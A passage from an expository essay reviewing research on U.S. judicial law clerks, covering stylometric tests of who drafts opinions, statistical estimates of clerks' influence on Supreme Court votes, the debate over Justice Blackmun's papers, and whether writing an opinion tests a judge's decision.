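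Choi and Gulati used a simpler measure, how often judges cite themselves, reasoning that judges who write their own opinions remember them and cite them more often. Together with the length of opinions and how much that length varied, self-citation rates agreed more closely with the three judges' reputations. But a clerk also has good reason to cite the judge's earlier opinions, since they are easy to find and the judge presumably agrees with them. Rosenthal and Yoon therefore call self-citation a weak proxy. It also has little to do with style, since it measures which precedents the drafter looked up.

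### Variation within a year and between years

Carlson and colleagues use the yearly turnover of Supreme Court clerks to look for the clerks' influence without knowing who drafted what. If clerks shape a justice's style, that style should change from year to year as the clerks change. And if clerks in different chambers write alike, because they are of similar age and went to the same few law schools, the nine justices' opinions within any one year should become more alike.

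Their data cover 25,407 decisions from 1792 to 2008, with majority opinions, dissents and concurrences separated. They count 307 common words. The list is longer than Rosenthal and Yoon's but less careful, since it includes "fire" and "cry". For each justice and year, they calculate each word's share of the total count. They then compare that year's distribution with the distribution for the rest of the justice's career, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

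Both predictions hold. Over time, the Court's opinions within a given year have become more alike, while each justice's style has become less consistent from one year to the next. Among the 65 justices who served after 1885, those with more clerks per year were less consistent between years, even after allowing for how much each justice wrote. The researchers also looked for abrupt changes in the trends. When they estimated the date from the data, the largest change in the trend in similarity within a year came in 1926, soon after Congress began paying for legally trained clerks and well before the rise in V.

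However, the number of clerks increased over time, and much else changed too. Writing style drifts even without clerks, and Carlson and colleagues find that justices write much more like their contemporaries than like justices of earlier or later periods. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of clerks from other changes over time. In their results, an additional clerk is associated with lower consistency only up to about 1940, although clerks are supposed to have done most of their drafting after that. By then justices had similar numbers of clerks, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect of an additional one.

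Length could also affect these results, though in the opposite direction from its effect on V. A few extra uses of "which" change the word's share of the text much more in a short opinion than in a long one. As opinions get longer, their word shares move closer to the average for the year, so the Court may look more uniform only because its opinions have grown.

### Judge Easterbrook's clerks

All of these studies lack a list of the opinions that clerks actually drafted, which they would need to check their statistics. Easterbrook provided such a list. He writes his own opinions, except that he lets each clerk draft one, usually towards the end of the clerkship, which he then reviews and edits. He typically has two clerks a year.

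Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012), in *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, collected the signed opinions credited to Easterbrook from 1984 to 2010 and ranked each year's opinions by how much they differed from the others. They first ranked the opinions for terms that began in even-numbered years, and only then did Easterbrook tell them, in confidence, which of those his clerks had drafted. They then repeated the process for the odd-numbered years. With his permission, they also asked former clerks which opinions they had drafted. Some clerks could not be reached or no longer remembered, but the researchers identified 32 of the 38 clerk drafts they expected to find after 1990.

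Before looking for clerks, they tested their methods on an easier problem. For each of the 26 years, they added one opinion by another judge of the same court and called it an "Imposter". Judges on that court receive cases at random, so the subjects should be similar and any difference should come mainly from the writing.

#### Function words

One of their tests uses the same 63 function words. For each word i they calculate its share xᵢⱼ of all the words in opinion j, and then the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of that share across all the opinions. They treat each share as a draw from a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution and the 63 words as independent of one another. The log-likelihood of opinion j is then

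log L(j) = Σᵢ [ −½ log(2πσᵢ²) − (xᵢⱼ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) ]

A low log-likelihood means that an opinion's word use is unusual. Suppose "the" makes up 7 per cent of the words on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. If "the" makes up 9 per cent of an opinion, that is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the opinion's log-likelihood is about 3.1 (2.5²/2) lower than if the figure were exactly 7 per cent.

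The article's first term has σᵢ where the normal distribution requires σᵢ². This error doesn't affect the ranking, because that term is the same for every opinion. In most years the test ranked the other judge's opinion in the most suspicious third, and in four years among the top three.

#### Rare words

Another test counts rare words, on the theory that an opinion full of words Easterbrook seldom uses may have been written by someone else. But a word may be rare only because the case is unusual. For example, one of his opinions concerns a disputed racehorse and uses many words like "foal". Bodwin and colleagues therefore count only words that appear in more than five opinions but no more than 100 times in total. These make up a fraction p = 0.0485 of all the words.

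A 4,000-word opinion should contain about 0.0485 × 4,000 = 194 rare words. The actual number will vary by chance, and the researchers assume that it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of scattered events. They flag an opinion if a count at least as high as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. With 194 expected, the chance of 217 or more is about 5.5 per cent and the chance of 218 or more is about 4.8 per cent, so the test flags the opinion if it has at least 218 rare words. That threshold is 24 more than expected, or roughly one extra rare word in every 170 words, which a reader would not notice.

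The test flagged 8 of the 26 opinions by other judges (31 per cent) and 63 of the 1,630 credited to Easterbrook (4 per cent), so it flagged other judges' opinions at about eight times the rate of those credited to him. But because there were far more of his, only 8 of the 71 flagged opinions (11 per cent) were by other judges. Some of the 63 may have been clerks' drafts, since the collection still included 32 known ones. Even if all 32 were flagged, Easterbrook apparently wrote the other 31 himself.

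The test would probably work less well in a chambers where clerks draft half the opinions, because it needs a large body of the judge's own writing to show which words the judge seldom uses, and a judge who delegates doesn't produce one. If it worked equally well there, a higher proportion of its flags would be correct.

#### The combined score

The researchers added two tests. One compares punctuation, and in half of the years it ranked the other judge's opinion among the most suspicious tenth. The other uses principal component analysis to find combinations of the 100 most common words that account for most of the variation between opinions. The combination that accounted for the most variation followed the date of the opinion and did not help identify the judge. The next one separated Easterbrook from his colleagues well.

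They then combined the four tests into one score, with weights chosen to pick out the other judges' opinions. The formula is supposed to give a number near 1 for an opinion by someone else and near 0 for one by Easterbrook, but with the published weights, the most suspicious opinion possible would score only about 0.08. The score can therefore rank opinions, but it can't support a claim that someone else wrote a particular one.

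On a new set of opinions by other judges, the score ranked the other judge's opinion as most suspicious in 8 of the 26 years. These opinions averaged about the 26th percentile, where the first percentile is the most suspicious and random guessing would average 50. The clerks' drafts averaged about the 45th.

That differs only slightly from 50, and the difference is significant only at the 90 per cent level, which is a weak test. Bodwin and colleagues conclude that clerks write in almost, but not quite, the same style as Easterbrook. The evidence that the styles are similar is much stronger than the evidence that they differ, because an average over so few drafts can easily shift by several points through chance.

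The researchers tested whether the score did badly because they had tuned it to find judges instead of clerks. They recalculated the weights using the clerks' drafts from even-numbered years and tried the new formula on those from odd-numbered years. The average moved from the 45th percentile to the 40th, which was not a significant improvement. They infer that the clerks' drafts are inherently harder to detect. But they recalculated the weights from only part of an already short list of drafts, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

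The drafts could be hard to detect because the clerks had spent most of a year reading Easterbrook's prose and had good reason to imitate it, and because he edited what they wrote. The study used only the published opinions, so it can't separate the effects of imitation and editing. Bodwin and colleagues think that other judges' clerks, who start drafting sooner and may get less supervision, would be easier to distinguish from their judges. That seems likely, but testing it would require another judge willing to disclose which opinions clerks drafted.

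### Opinions without a name

Courts also issue some opinions "per curiam", in the name of the court and without a named author. A researcher can try to identify which justice's chambers such an opinion came from. For each pair of justices, Rosenthal and Yoon labelled one justice's opinions −1 and the other's +1, and found the weights on the 63 function words that best predicted the label. To test this method, they left out one opinion at a time, fitted the weights to the rest, and checked whether those weights predicted the omitted opinion's label.

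The method recognised 94 per cent of Breyer's opinions when the alternative was Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and 96 per cent of hers when the alternative was Breyer. It did much worse with Clarence Thomas, recognising only 40 per cent of his opinions when the alternative was O'Connor, which is worse than chance. Li and colleagues built on this work to study the Court's unsigned opinions, using words and phrases selected to predict the author. According to Carlson and colleagues, their two models were right on more than 75 per cent of opinions whose author was known.

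These models are trained on published opinions, including those that clerks drafted. The style labelled as Ginsburg's therefore includes her clerks' imitations of her writing, as edited by her. A correct attribution identifies the chambers an opinion came from, but not who in the chambers wrote it.

In an unpublished 2014 paper, Ian Sulam tried to distinguish the clerk's writing from the justice's. He profiled each clerk's style from the clerk's memos about requests for review, and each justice's style from the justice's books, articles and previous year's opinions. His models attributed the opinion to the justice in nearly all cases. But the comparison is biased towards the justice, because an opinion is likely to resemble other opinions more than a memo, and clerks may have drafted the previous year's opinions too.

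### From style to reasoning

Rosenthal and Yoon describe their evidence as circumstantial and list other explanations for the scores. Some justices may have a more variable style than others. A low score may mean that the justice writes alone, that the justice edits heavily, or that the clerks are good mimics. Brennan reportedly let two early clerks, one of them Posner, draft opinions throughout their clerkship because they could imitate his style. A judge who leaves all the drafting to one career clerk could also have a very low score, because one person would write everything.

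Some of the text in an opinion comes from outside the chambers. Sulam ran the Court's opinions through plagiarism-detection software and found that about 7 per cent of the text matched the lower court's opinion and nearly 7 per cent matched the parties' briefs. Some overlap is expected, because opinions have to quote statutes and the decisions under review. But quoted passages also contain function words, and the amount a court must quote varies by case, so quotation can change an opinion's function-word counts regardless of who drafted it.

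Even a perfect test of authorship would show only who chose the words. Suppose that in the eviction case Judge Moreno had liked her clerk's argument about the missing signature but disliked his prose, and had rewritten the whole draft herself. Every test in this literature would correctly identify Moreno as the writer, even though the ground of the decision was the clerk's idea. If she had instead thought of the missing signature herself, outlined the argument in detail and left the clerk to write it up, the tests would identify the clerk, although the reasoning was hers.

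More data can't solve this problem. Function words help identify a writer because their frequency hardly depends on what the writer is arguing, so they can't show who thought of the argument. Bodwin and colleagues suggest that clerks who have learned to write like Easterbrook may also have learned to think like him, but they present this as a guess for future work, and their study measured only style.

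Rehnquist, who defended letting clerks write first drafts, said a justice must keep "control not merely of the outcome of the case, but of the explanation". A judge can control the explanation even when the opinion is in someone else's style, for instance by choosing the legal ground in advance or by rejecting drafts that rest on the wrong one. To find out whether a judge did so, a researcher would need the judge's instructions, the successive drafts and the judge's comments on them, which stay in chambers for most opinions.

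## Whether clerks change votes or legal grounds

In the eviction case, Judge Moreno had already voted when her clerk found the missing signature. If he had instead talked her out of affirming before oral argument, the vote would still have been hers, but he would have helped produce the decision as well as the explanation. The opinion might then have described her reasoning more accurately, because it would have contained the argument that persuaded her. Critics of clerks would find this more worrying, since nobody appointed him to judge.

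A clerk can also change the legal ground without changing the result. Researchers have studied clerks' influence on results by counting votes, and their influence on legal grounds mostly by reading justices' private papers. Most of this work concerns the Supreme Court.

### The 1957 exchange

William Rehnquist, a young Arizona lawyer and former Supreme Court clerk, started the public argument about clerks' influence with an article in *U.S. News & World Report* in December 1957. According to *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Peppers and Zorn, 2008), he thought that most clerks were liberal and that "unconscious slanting" of their memos might affect which cases the justices agreed to hear. He did not think that clerks decided the cases. In a passage reprinted in *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019), he dismissed the idea of the clerk as a "legal Rasputin",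 writing that an eminent middle-aged lawyer would hardly give up his own views because "a stripling clerk" told him to.

Several former clerks replied. William Rogers answered in the same magazine in February 1958, under a headline that described clerks' work as "not decisive of ultimate result". Rehnquist defended himself in the same issue, and Alexander Bickel followed in the *New York Times* that April. Senator John Stennis once suggested that Congress should set minimum standards for clerks and approve the justices' choices.

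The former clerks were arguing from what they had seen in one or two chambers. Fifty years later, Peppers and Zorn used a survey. Of 532 former clerks who named the party closer to their views during the clerkship, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 the Republicans. The survey only roughly supports what Rehnquist said about the 1950s, because the clerks had served at various times from 1940 to 2004, and it doesn't show that their politics affected anything.

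### Justices hire clerks who agree with them

Justices with liberal clerks cast more liberal votes, but they would even if clerks had no influence, because liberal justices tend to hire liberals. Peppers and Zorn estimate that a typical clerk of the most conservative justices, such as Antonin Scalia, had a 51 per cent chance of being a Republican, compared with 12 per cent for a clerk of the most liberal, such as Thurgood Marshall.

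Some justices have denied using ideology to choose clerks. Peppers and Zorn think their figures cast doubt on these denials, because modern applicants apply to all nine justices at once rather than choosing among them by politics. That argument is weaker for earlier decades, when hiring was less uniform. Justices also don't always hire clerks who agree with them. Scalia often deliberately chose a liberal "counter-clerk", and Anthony Kennedy at times had a group of conservative lawyers and judges screen his applicants. Bonica and colleagues suggest that both justices may have believed that clerks could affect their decisions.

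Peppers and Zorn put the clerks' politics and the justice's into one statistical model of votes cast between 1953 and 2005 to separate their effects. For clerks who had not answered the survey, they predicted the clerk's party from the justice's ideology, the clerk's sex, law school and other facts. They found that replacing an all-Republican group of clerks with an all-Democratic one raised the probability of a liberal vote from 0.39 to 0.52. Replacing the most conservative justice with the most liberal raised it from 0.34 to 0.62, an increase about twice as large.

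These estimates depend on a score for each justice's ideology that stays fixed from the time of appointment. Harry Blackmun, for example, became markedly more liberal over the two decades after Richard Nixon appointed him in 1970. If he also hired more liberal clerks as he changed, a model with a fixed score would attribute votes to the clerks' influence that he would have cast anyway.

Peppers and Zorn knew this and tried other versions of the model. In the original, a change from all-Democratic to all-Republican clerks cuts the odds of a liberal vote by 40 per cent. When they gave each justice a separate baseline, the figure fell to about 22 per cent, but a baseline is also fixed, so it can't reflect changes in a justice over time. Using a score for each justice that changes over time gave about 25 per cent, but that score is calculated from the justice's votes, which the model is supposed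 to explain. Peppers and Zorn say their findings don't establish how clerks exert any influence.

### The same justice with different clerks

Bonica and colleagues used the timing of hiring to study the problem. They first measured clerks' politics from political donations, which gave a finer measure than party. Donors are scored by whether the candidates they give to are favoured by liberal or conservative donors, with lower scores being more liberal. The scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among American donors. Only about 5 per cent of the public has ever donated, but the researchers found donations for 1,149 of the 1,599 clerks, or 72 per cent. The clerks' average was −0.50, not far from Bill Clinton's −0.68.

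Let y be the share of a justice's votes in term t that are conservative, c the average score of that term's clerks, and d the justice's own ideology, which nobody can observe directly. The model is

yₜ = βcₜ + dₜ

and β is the clerks' influence. Subtracting the previous term gives

Δyₜ = βΔcₜ + Δdₜ

If changes in the clerks (Δc) are unrelated to changes in the justice (Δd), then comparing Δy with Δc gives β. The two changes would normally be related, because a justice who moves to the right may hire clerks who are further to the right. But justices hire early. A clerk who started in July 2015 probably got the offer in 2014, based on the justice's views then. If those views changed unexpectedly in the winter of 2015, the change could not have affected the hiring.

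A slow, steady drift could still affect both hiring and votes, so Bonica and colleagues also allow each justice a separate trend. They remove the effect of anything that moved all the justices in a given term, such as an unusual set of cases. They then test whether a justice votes more conservatively than expected in a year when the clerks happen to be more conservative than the year before.

The design would fail if justices' views shifted rapidly for several years at a time. A justice moving right during such a period would hire more conservative clerks, and would have moved further right by the time they arrived, regardless of their influence. Controlling for a straight-line trend would not remove this problem. Bonica and colleagues therefore checked whether a term's votes followed the politics of clerks from the two terms before and the two terms after, and found no clear relationship.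 If the justices' own drift explained the result, they should already have been voting more like the incoming clerks before those clerks arrived.

Clerks were also hired later than the simplest version of the design requires. In a survey of former clerks, 62 gave some information about when they received their offers, which came on average ten months before they started. So some justices could have heard a few of the previous term's cases before hiring. When the researchers used only cases argued from January onwards, the estimate stayed the same size but became less certain.

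### About two votes a year

The data cover 66,209 votes from 1960 to 2009. Bonica and colleagues' main estimate is that a one-unit shift to the right in the clerks' average score raises the conservative share of the justice's votes by 1 percentage point. The standard error is 0.4, so the true figure could plausibly be close to zero or nearly 2 points. When they did not allow for drift in the justices' own views, the estimate was 1.7 points, which suggests that this drift accounted for a good part of the larger figure.

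For the average justice, the most liberal and most conservative groups of clerks are 1.96 units apart, so replacing one group with the other would change the conservative share of the justice's votes by about 2 percentage points. The article gives this as 4 per cent, relative to the average conservative share of 46.8 per cent. The Court decided about 92 cases a term in the 2000s, so the replacement would have changed roughly two of a justice's votes a year.

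This figure could be too low because the donation data have gaps. If the missing clerks resemble the others, measurement error hides part of the effect, and a simulation gave a true figure of 2 points per unit instead of 1. Most clerks also donated only after the clerkship, when their politics might have changed. Using only donations within five years of the clerkship gave 1.2 points. Bonica and colleagues could not entirely rule out that working for a justice in a conservative year makes a clerk more conservative later. They think this is unlikely to explain much, because a very small difference in a year's cases would have to change someone's politics a lot.

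Two votes a year is a much smaller effect than the shift of 13 percentage points that Peppers and Zorn found. The comparison isn't exact, because few justices go from all-Democratic to all-Republican clerks. But Bonica and colleagues account better for justices who change over time, so theirs is the better estimate of the average effect.

### Prominent and close cases

The average combines effects that differ greatly between cases. The table shows how many percentage points a one-unit shift to the right adds to the conservative share in each kind of case and in the remaining cases. The figures are sums of coefficients from Bonica and colleagues' article.

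| Kind of case | Effect in these cases | Effect in the others |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the *New York Times* | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Rated "major" by *Congressional Quarterly* | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Not unanimous | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

The article summarises the first three rows as effects of 17, 22 and 12 per cent between a justice's most liberal and most conservative clerks. Those percentages seem to be based on the gap between the two columns, but the effects within each kind of case come to about 18, 21 and 9 per cent. By subject, the effect was largest in First Amendment cases (3.0 points) and civil rights cases (2.4 points).

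Bonica and colleagues conclude that clerks persuade justices and do not simply decide for them. A justice who delegated decisions would presumably delegate the dull ones, but clerks' effect on votes appears in cases that a justice is likely to care about. This inference is reasonable, but it leaves out a possibility that the researchers themselves mention. A justice may engage fully with a famous case and still rely on a clerk to read the record. A slanted memo would then matter most when the justice is undecided, and the votes would look the same as if the clerk had argued openly.

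The results for divided cases also need careful interpretation. Anyone's influence has little room to show in a unanimous case, and a clerk who talks a justice out of joining the other eight helps make the case divided. These effects don't explain the whole pattern, because the tests for front-page and major cases gave similar results when repeated using only non-unanimous decisions.

Bonica and colleagues compared justices whose clerks write first drafts with justices who write their own, which bears on whether drafting gives clerks more influence on votes. The clerks' effect on votes was 1.7 points larger where they drafted, but with a standard error of 1.8. Rosenthal and Yoon's V score, which measures variation in a justice's style, did no better at predicting influence. These results are too imprecise to show whether clerks who draft have more influence. The study also averages all the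 clerks in a chambers, so its results don't link the clerk who drafted an opinion to the vote in that case.

Drafting is unlikely to change most votes because the justices usually vote before anyone starts writing. Posner's mistaken draft for Justice Brennan in Sanders v. United States (1963) is memorable because the decision followed the draft. Clerks have a better chance of changing a vote through a bench memo or a conversation beforehand. Laurence Tribe, later a Harvard law professor, has described his part in swaying Katz v. United States, a 1967 decision on wiretapping. Bonica and colleagues note that former clerks who tell such stories may exaggerate their own importance.

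### What votes leave out

Vote databases record whether a justice voted for the liberal or the conservative side, but not the legal grounds for the vote. In the leaflet case, Moreno's vote to affirm would count the same whether her clerk wrote about standing or about the ban. Even if clerks never changed a vote, they could still be deciding much of the law by choosing the grounds.

Bonica and colleagues leave the legal analysis in opinions to future research. Peppers and Zorn expect clerks to influence that analysis more than votes, because justices have firm views about who should win. This seems likely and fits judges' descriptions of their chambers, but neither study tests it. A researcher would need the papers from a judge's chambers to trace a legal ground to the person who suggested it.

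### Justice Blackmun's papers

Justice Blackmun kept unusually full files, which opened to the public in March 2004. The historian Garrow used them in *The Brains Behind Blackmun* (2005) to argue that Blackmun gave his clerks more control over his thinking and writing than any other justice in memory. Garrow called what happened in Blackmun's chambers, especially after 1990, "a scandalous abdication of judicial responsibility".

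In the same article, Garrow conceded that he had no evidence that a clerk ever decided or changed one of Blackmun's votes, or that Blackmun ever voted without understanding what he was doing. His accusation was therefore mainly about who supplied the reasons and the words.

Others who had read the evidence objected almost at once. Kobylka (2005), a political scientist finishing a biography of Blackmun, agreed that the justice increasingly relied on clerks for drafting as he aged. But he saw a large difference between having clerks carry out a justice's wishes and handing them the justice's job. Blackmun continued to prepare careful notes for oral argument and to record what the justices said in conference, which suggests that he was still deciding cases himself.

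Their disagreement is easiest to follow in Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, had said in his notes on a 1971 abortion case that he "would not be offended" by extending the right of privacy to abortion. So he had the basic ground of Roe in mind before the lawyers argued the case.

The details of the rule came later. Blackmun and his clerks discussed dividing pregnancy into trimesters. The opinion also had to specify when the state's interest in the fetus becomes strong enough to justify restrictions. According to Kobylka, the draft moved from quickening, when a woman first feels movement, to viability, when the fetus could survive outside the womb, and then to a combination of the two. He found in the papers of Blackmun, Brennan and Marshall that other justices pressed for these changes. But those justices also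 had clerks, and Bonica and colleagues cite a later article by Garrow on the clerks' part in Roe. Blackmun's files can show that a suggestion came from another justice's chambers without showing who there first thought of it.

Kobylka's other main objection is that the files leave out Blackmun's conversations with his clerks. Blackmun ate breakfast with them every day and talked to them about their work, but nobody wrote those conversations down. A memo in which a clerk seems to tell the justice what to do may only repeat what Blackmun said at breakfast. This possibility weakens Garrow's case but doesn't prove Kobylka's, since the clerks could also have used breakfast to persuade Blackmun.

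Kerr (2005), in *A Different Take on Blackmun and His Clerks*, thought that Garrow had not made his case, at least in a magazine article of that length. Part of Garrow's evidence was that clerks wrote to Blackmun without enough deference, but tone is poor evidence of control, since a secure judge may enjoy being contradicted. Garrow also relied on an interview about Blackmun's opinion in Bowers v. Hardwick, a 1986 case about a sodomy law. Kerr found the anecdote troubling but noted that Blackmun was by then retired, in his late eighties, and recalling an opinion from a decade earlier. Balkin (2005), in *More on Blackmun and His Clerks*, had read most of the same memos for a book on Roe and formed a different impression from Garrow's.

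Garrow said the real issue was wider than Blackmun. According to SCOTUSblog's *David Garrow on Harry Blackmun*, he asked whether having four clerks each encourages justices to do far less of their own work than they would with one. We can't answer that from one justice's papers, and Blackmun was unusual in how much work he delegated and how many of his papers he kept.

### Changes of mind before the final vote

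Private papers can also show changes that a list of final votes omits. Garrow (1999), in *The Lowest Form of Animal Life?*, retells a story from C. Dickerson Williams, who clerked for Chief Justice William Howard Taft. In December 1924 the justices voted in conference to affirm a ruling that the Senate had no power to conduct an investigation, but twenty-five months later they unanimously decided the opposite. The case would look easy in a database of final votes. Williams did not attribute the change to a clerk, and justices do change their minds for other reasons.

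Black and Boyd, in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, used Blackmun's papers to account statistically for how a justice was already inclined to vote, since a justice who follows a clerk's recommendation may have already intended to vote that way. Their study covered 305 requests for review over four terms. The same method would help researchers study final decisions if enough justices had recorded their views before reading the clerk's memo.

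The evidence supports a small average influence of clerks on Supreme Court votes, probably concentrated in close and important cases. It does not support the idea that clerks routinely decide who wins. We can infer little from it about ordinary appeals courts, where judges have far more cases and less time for each. Moreno may depend on her clerk's memo more than a justice does, or her cases may leave less room for politics.

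Clerks probably influence legal grounds more than votes, but the evidence is thinner. Judges and former clerks describe clerks choosing arguments, and the leaflet case shows how much such a choice can matter. But nobody has measured how often a clerk's ground replaces the one a judge would have used, and readers of the fullest archive disagree even about a single justice.

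## Writing as a test of the decision

Sometimes a judge votes for a result but can't find a way to defend it when writing the opinion. American judges then say that the opinion "won't write". Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, quotes Judge Alvin Rubin, who explained the phrase as jargon for being unable to reach the desired result "in acceptable professional form". Rubin thought most judges had experienced this. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, quotes Judge Patricia Wald, who wrote that it was "not so unusual" to adjust or even switch the intended reasons or result midway because the opinion would not write.

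Studies of votes and private papers look for what clerks add to a decision. The judges' saying suggests that a judge may also lose something by not writing the opinion, even if the clerk has no views of his own.

In the eviction case, Judge Moreno voted to reverse because she thought the landlord's notice came too late. Suppose she writes the opinion herself. She looks for an authority to support the rule that a late notice is void, and finds the old precedent that excuses short delays. Now she has to say how late this notice was, so she checks the trial record and learns that it was three days late. She tries to explain why the precedent doesn't apply, perhaps because the tenant in that case had a lawyer, but the earlier court didn't rely on that fact, so her reason for reversing fails.

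She then looks for another one. If she notices that nobody signed the notice, the tenant still wins, but for a different reason. If the landlord did sign and she finds nothing else, she has to tell her two colleagues that she now thinks the tenant should lose. They may agree, or one of them may offer to write the opinion that she couldn't.

Moreno only had to say that the notice was late when she voted in conference. Writing the opinion also required her to state a rule, find support for it, apply it to the facts and answer the landlord's best argument, and she could fail at any of these steps.

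However, this test catches only some mistakes. Posner writes that in a substantial fraction of the civil appeals argued in his court, a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. A judge who votes out of prejudice in such a case will have no trouble writing the opinion. Judges may also be reluctant to change their votes when writing reveals a problem. Posner thinks that once a judge has announced even a tentative vote, the wish to save face may keep him from changing it when colleagues argue against it. Finding a problem alone at his desk is less embarrassing, but he would still have to tell his colleagues about it.

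### When a clerk meets the difficulty

Now suppose Moreno tells her clerk to reverse because the notice was late. He finds the same precedent and reads the same record, but he can't change the vote. He can tell Moreno about the problem or look for another ground, as he did when he found the missing signature. He can also avoid the problem by citing the precedent in passing and calling the delay "significant" without giving the number of days. Moreno would then read a fluent draft that supports her vote, and would have little reason to look up the precedent.

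A conscientious clerk would tell Moreno that a precedent stands in the way. But he has been a lawyer for only a few months, and he may assume that a more experienced lawyer could make the argument work. Even if he does tell her, she hasn't tried to get around the precedent herself, so she may underestimate the problem and tell him to try again.

Judge Goodwin estimated that a clerk's view prevailed over his own in about one case a year. If he was counting such reports, his estimate suggests that they seldom changed the result in his chambers. No comparable figure exists for judges who write their own opinions, so we can't tell whether one case a year is low.

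Other people may also catch the problem. The landlord's lawyer has probably cited the precedent, which makes it harder for the clerk to play down. A dissenting judge would have a strong reason to mention that the notice was only three days late. If the panel is unanimous, though, the other two judges have less reason to check.

How much a judge loses by delegating the writing of an opinion depends partly on what the writing is for. Oldfather describes how the philosopher Martin Golding compared a judicial opinion to a scientific experiment. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing in front of a fire, but chemists needed other evidence to show that it was right. A judge may likewise reach a result through a hunch, and writing the opinion tests whether the law supports it.

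If Golding is right, delegation need not do much harm. A chemist can let an assistant run an experiment, as long as the assistant reports bad results and the chemist is willing to give up the theory. Oldfather thinks this view separates deciding from justifying too sharply, because the reasons a court gives are part of what it decides. He also thinks that people change their understanding of a subject by writing about it. If so, a judge who leaves the writing to a clerk misses that learning, even if the clerk reports any problems with the decision.

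### What writing does to the writer

Oldfather relies here on the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who distinguish two ways of writing. Inexperienced writers mostly put down what they already know, while more practised ones rework their ideas as they write. For example, a writer may try to define a term for her readers, realise that she isn't sure what she means by it, and have to rethink her argument. Moreno might write that a notice needs "a signature" and only then wonder whether a typed name counts.

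Posner made a similar argument in a 1995 article that both Oldfather and Liu quote. He wrote that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may seem half-baked on paper, partly because the writer begins to imagine how readers will react. He also wrote that many writers have only a general idea of what they will write until they start. "A link is somehow forged between the unconscious and the pen", and a judge who doesn't write loses it. If so, she loses both a warning about bad arguments and ideas she would have had only by writing, and a clerk can't report those ideas to her.

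But writing doesn't always improve thinking. Oldfather reviews experiments, mostly with lay people, in which explaining one's reasoning helped with some tasks and hurt with others. In a puzzle that required moving discs between pegs in a logical order, people who talked it through did better than people who worked silently. In three experiments by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, people who wrote out their thinking were less influenced by how a question was worded.

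Explaining made people worse at recognising faces. People who had to describe their thinking also solved fewer puzzles that depend on a sudden insight. In one of these, a prisoner has a rope half as long as he needs, but escapes by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The solution is that he separates the strands lengthwise. People who described their thinking seem to have concentrated on whatever was easiest to put into words.

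One of these findings is a problem for lawyers, who use analogies whenever they argue from precedent. Sieck and two colleagues asked people to judge how closely stories resembled one another. Those who had to justify their answers in writing paid more attention to superficial similarities and became worse at telling good analogies from bad ones. Similarly, a judge writing about an eviction notice might give too much weight to an earlier case because it also involved one. Oldfather warns that there is very little evidence on written explanations and that these tasks are very different from legal work. A judge also knows the subject and has days to notice a bad analogy.

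Oldfather concludes that writing probably helps with most of the questions that appeals courts decide, makes little difference where settled law gives a clear answer, and may do harm where the decision depends on many facts that are hard to put into words. Delegating the writing therefore does little harm in easy cases. He argues that where writing does help, delegating it means that it improves the clerk's analysis rather than the judge's.

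Judges also think while they edit, and an editor can ask what "a signature" means as easily as a writer can. Oldfather suspects that editing doesn't impose the same discipline as writing, but he leaves the question open. He cites David McGowan, a law professor, who argues that an editor doesn't have to choose words as systematically as a writer and is further removed from the parties and their dispute. This seems right about ordinary editing, because a writer has to fill a gap in the reasoning before she can go on, while an editor may find that the clerk has already filled it with something plausible. A judge who reads the main precedents herself and rewrites heavily would probably get much of the benefit of writing the opinion.

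A clerk also brings a second mind to the case. Oldfather and Peppers quote the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who in 1960 praised clerks as the best medicine yet found "against the hardening of a senior's mind and imagination". Clerks don't vote on the case, so they may recognise a bad argument that the judge would defend out of pride.

Caseload limits the alternatives to having clerks draft opinions. Annual filings in the federal appeals courts rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 60,661 in 2003, according to Oldfather's figures. If clerks didn't write opinions, many cases would probably get none. Between 1989 and 1996, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware disposed of about 60 per cent of its cases in one-sentence orders, which don't require the judge to write out any reasons. A clerk's draft is at least some test of the result. Judge Sykes said at the 2014 conference that the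 measure of whether reliance on clerks is good or bad is "simply the quality of the work product". That is a reasonable way to judge an opinion as a text, but a well-written draft can hide that a ground for the decision failed.

Judges could also explain more of their decisions aloud. English judges have long given most of their reasons orally and largely without preparation. Oldfather thinks the American preference for writing developed partly because of the country's size and its shortage of trained barristers. A judge who speaks from the bench has to put the reasons into words herself, though she can't reread them to find where they fail.

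### Experiments with judges in China

Liu tested whether writing reasons changes judges' decisions, using working judges in Zhejiang province who were attending training courses. In one experiment, the judges had to decide whether to reduce the compensation owed by a poor man who had hit someone while taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The victim spent 56 days in hospital, and the law required the man to pay full compensation, which was more than he could easily afford.

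All the judges decided the case and wrote reasons, but in different orders. Of the 44 who decided first, 14 (32 per cent) awarded full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 (65 per cent) who wrote their reasons first. Those who wrote first also awarded more on average, about 183,000 yuan compared with 138,000, and were less confident in their decisions, at 56 per cent compared with 69. Liu suggests that those who had already decided used the writing to convince themselves that they were right.

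This is a large effect for such a small change in procedure. But it isn't clear that the judges who wrote first decided better. They followed the rule more closely, and someone who thinks the husband deserved mercy would prefer the other group's awards. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025), an article on judges who must choose between a legal rule and a fair result, distinguishes a judge's vulnerability to bias from willingness to depart from a rule in a hard case.

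American appeals judges vote before anyone writes the opinion, which complicates the case for having judges write their own. In Liu's experiment, deciding before writing made judges more confident and less faithful to the rule. Even Posner, who wrote his own opinions, worked in that order, though he could still change his vote if he couldn't write an opinion that supported it. To get the full benefit of writing, a judge may need to start before she has decided.

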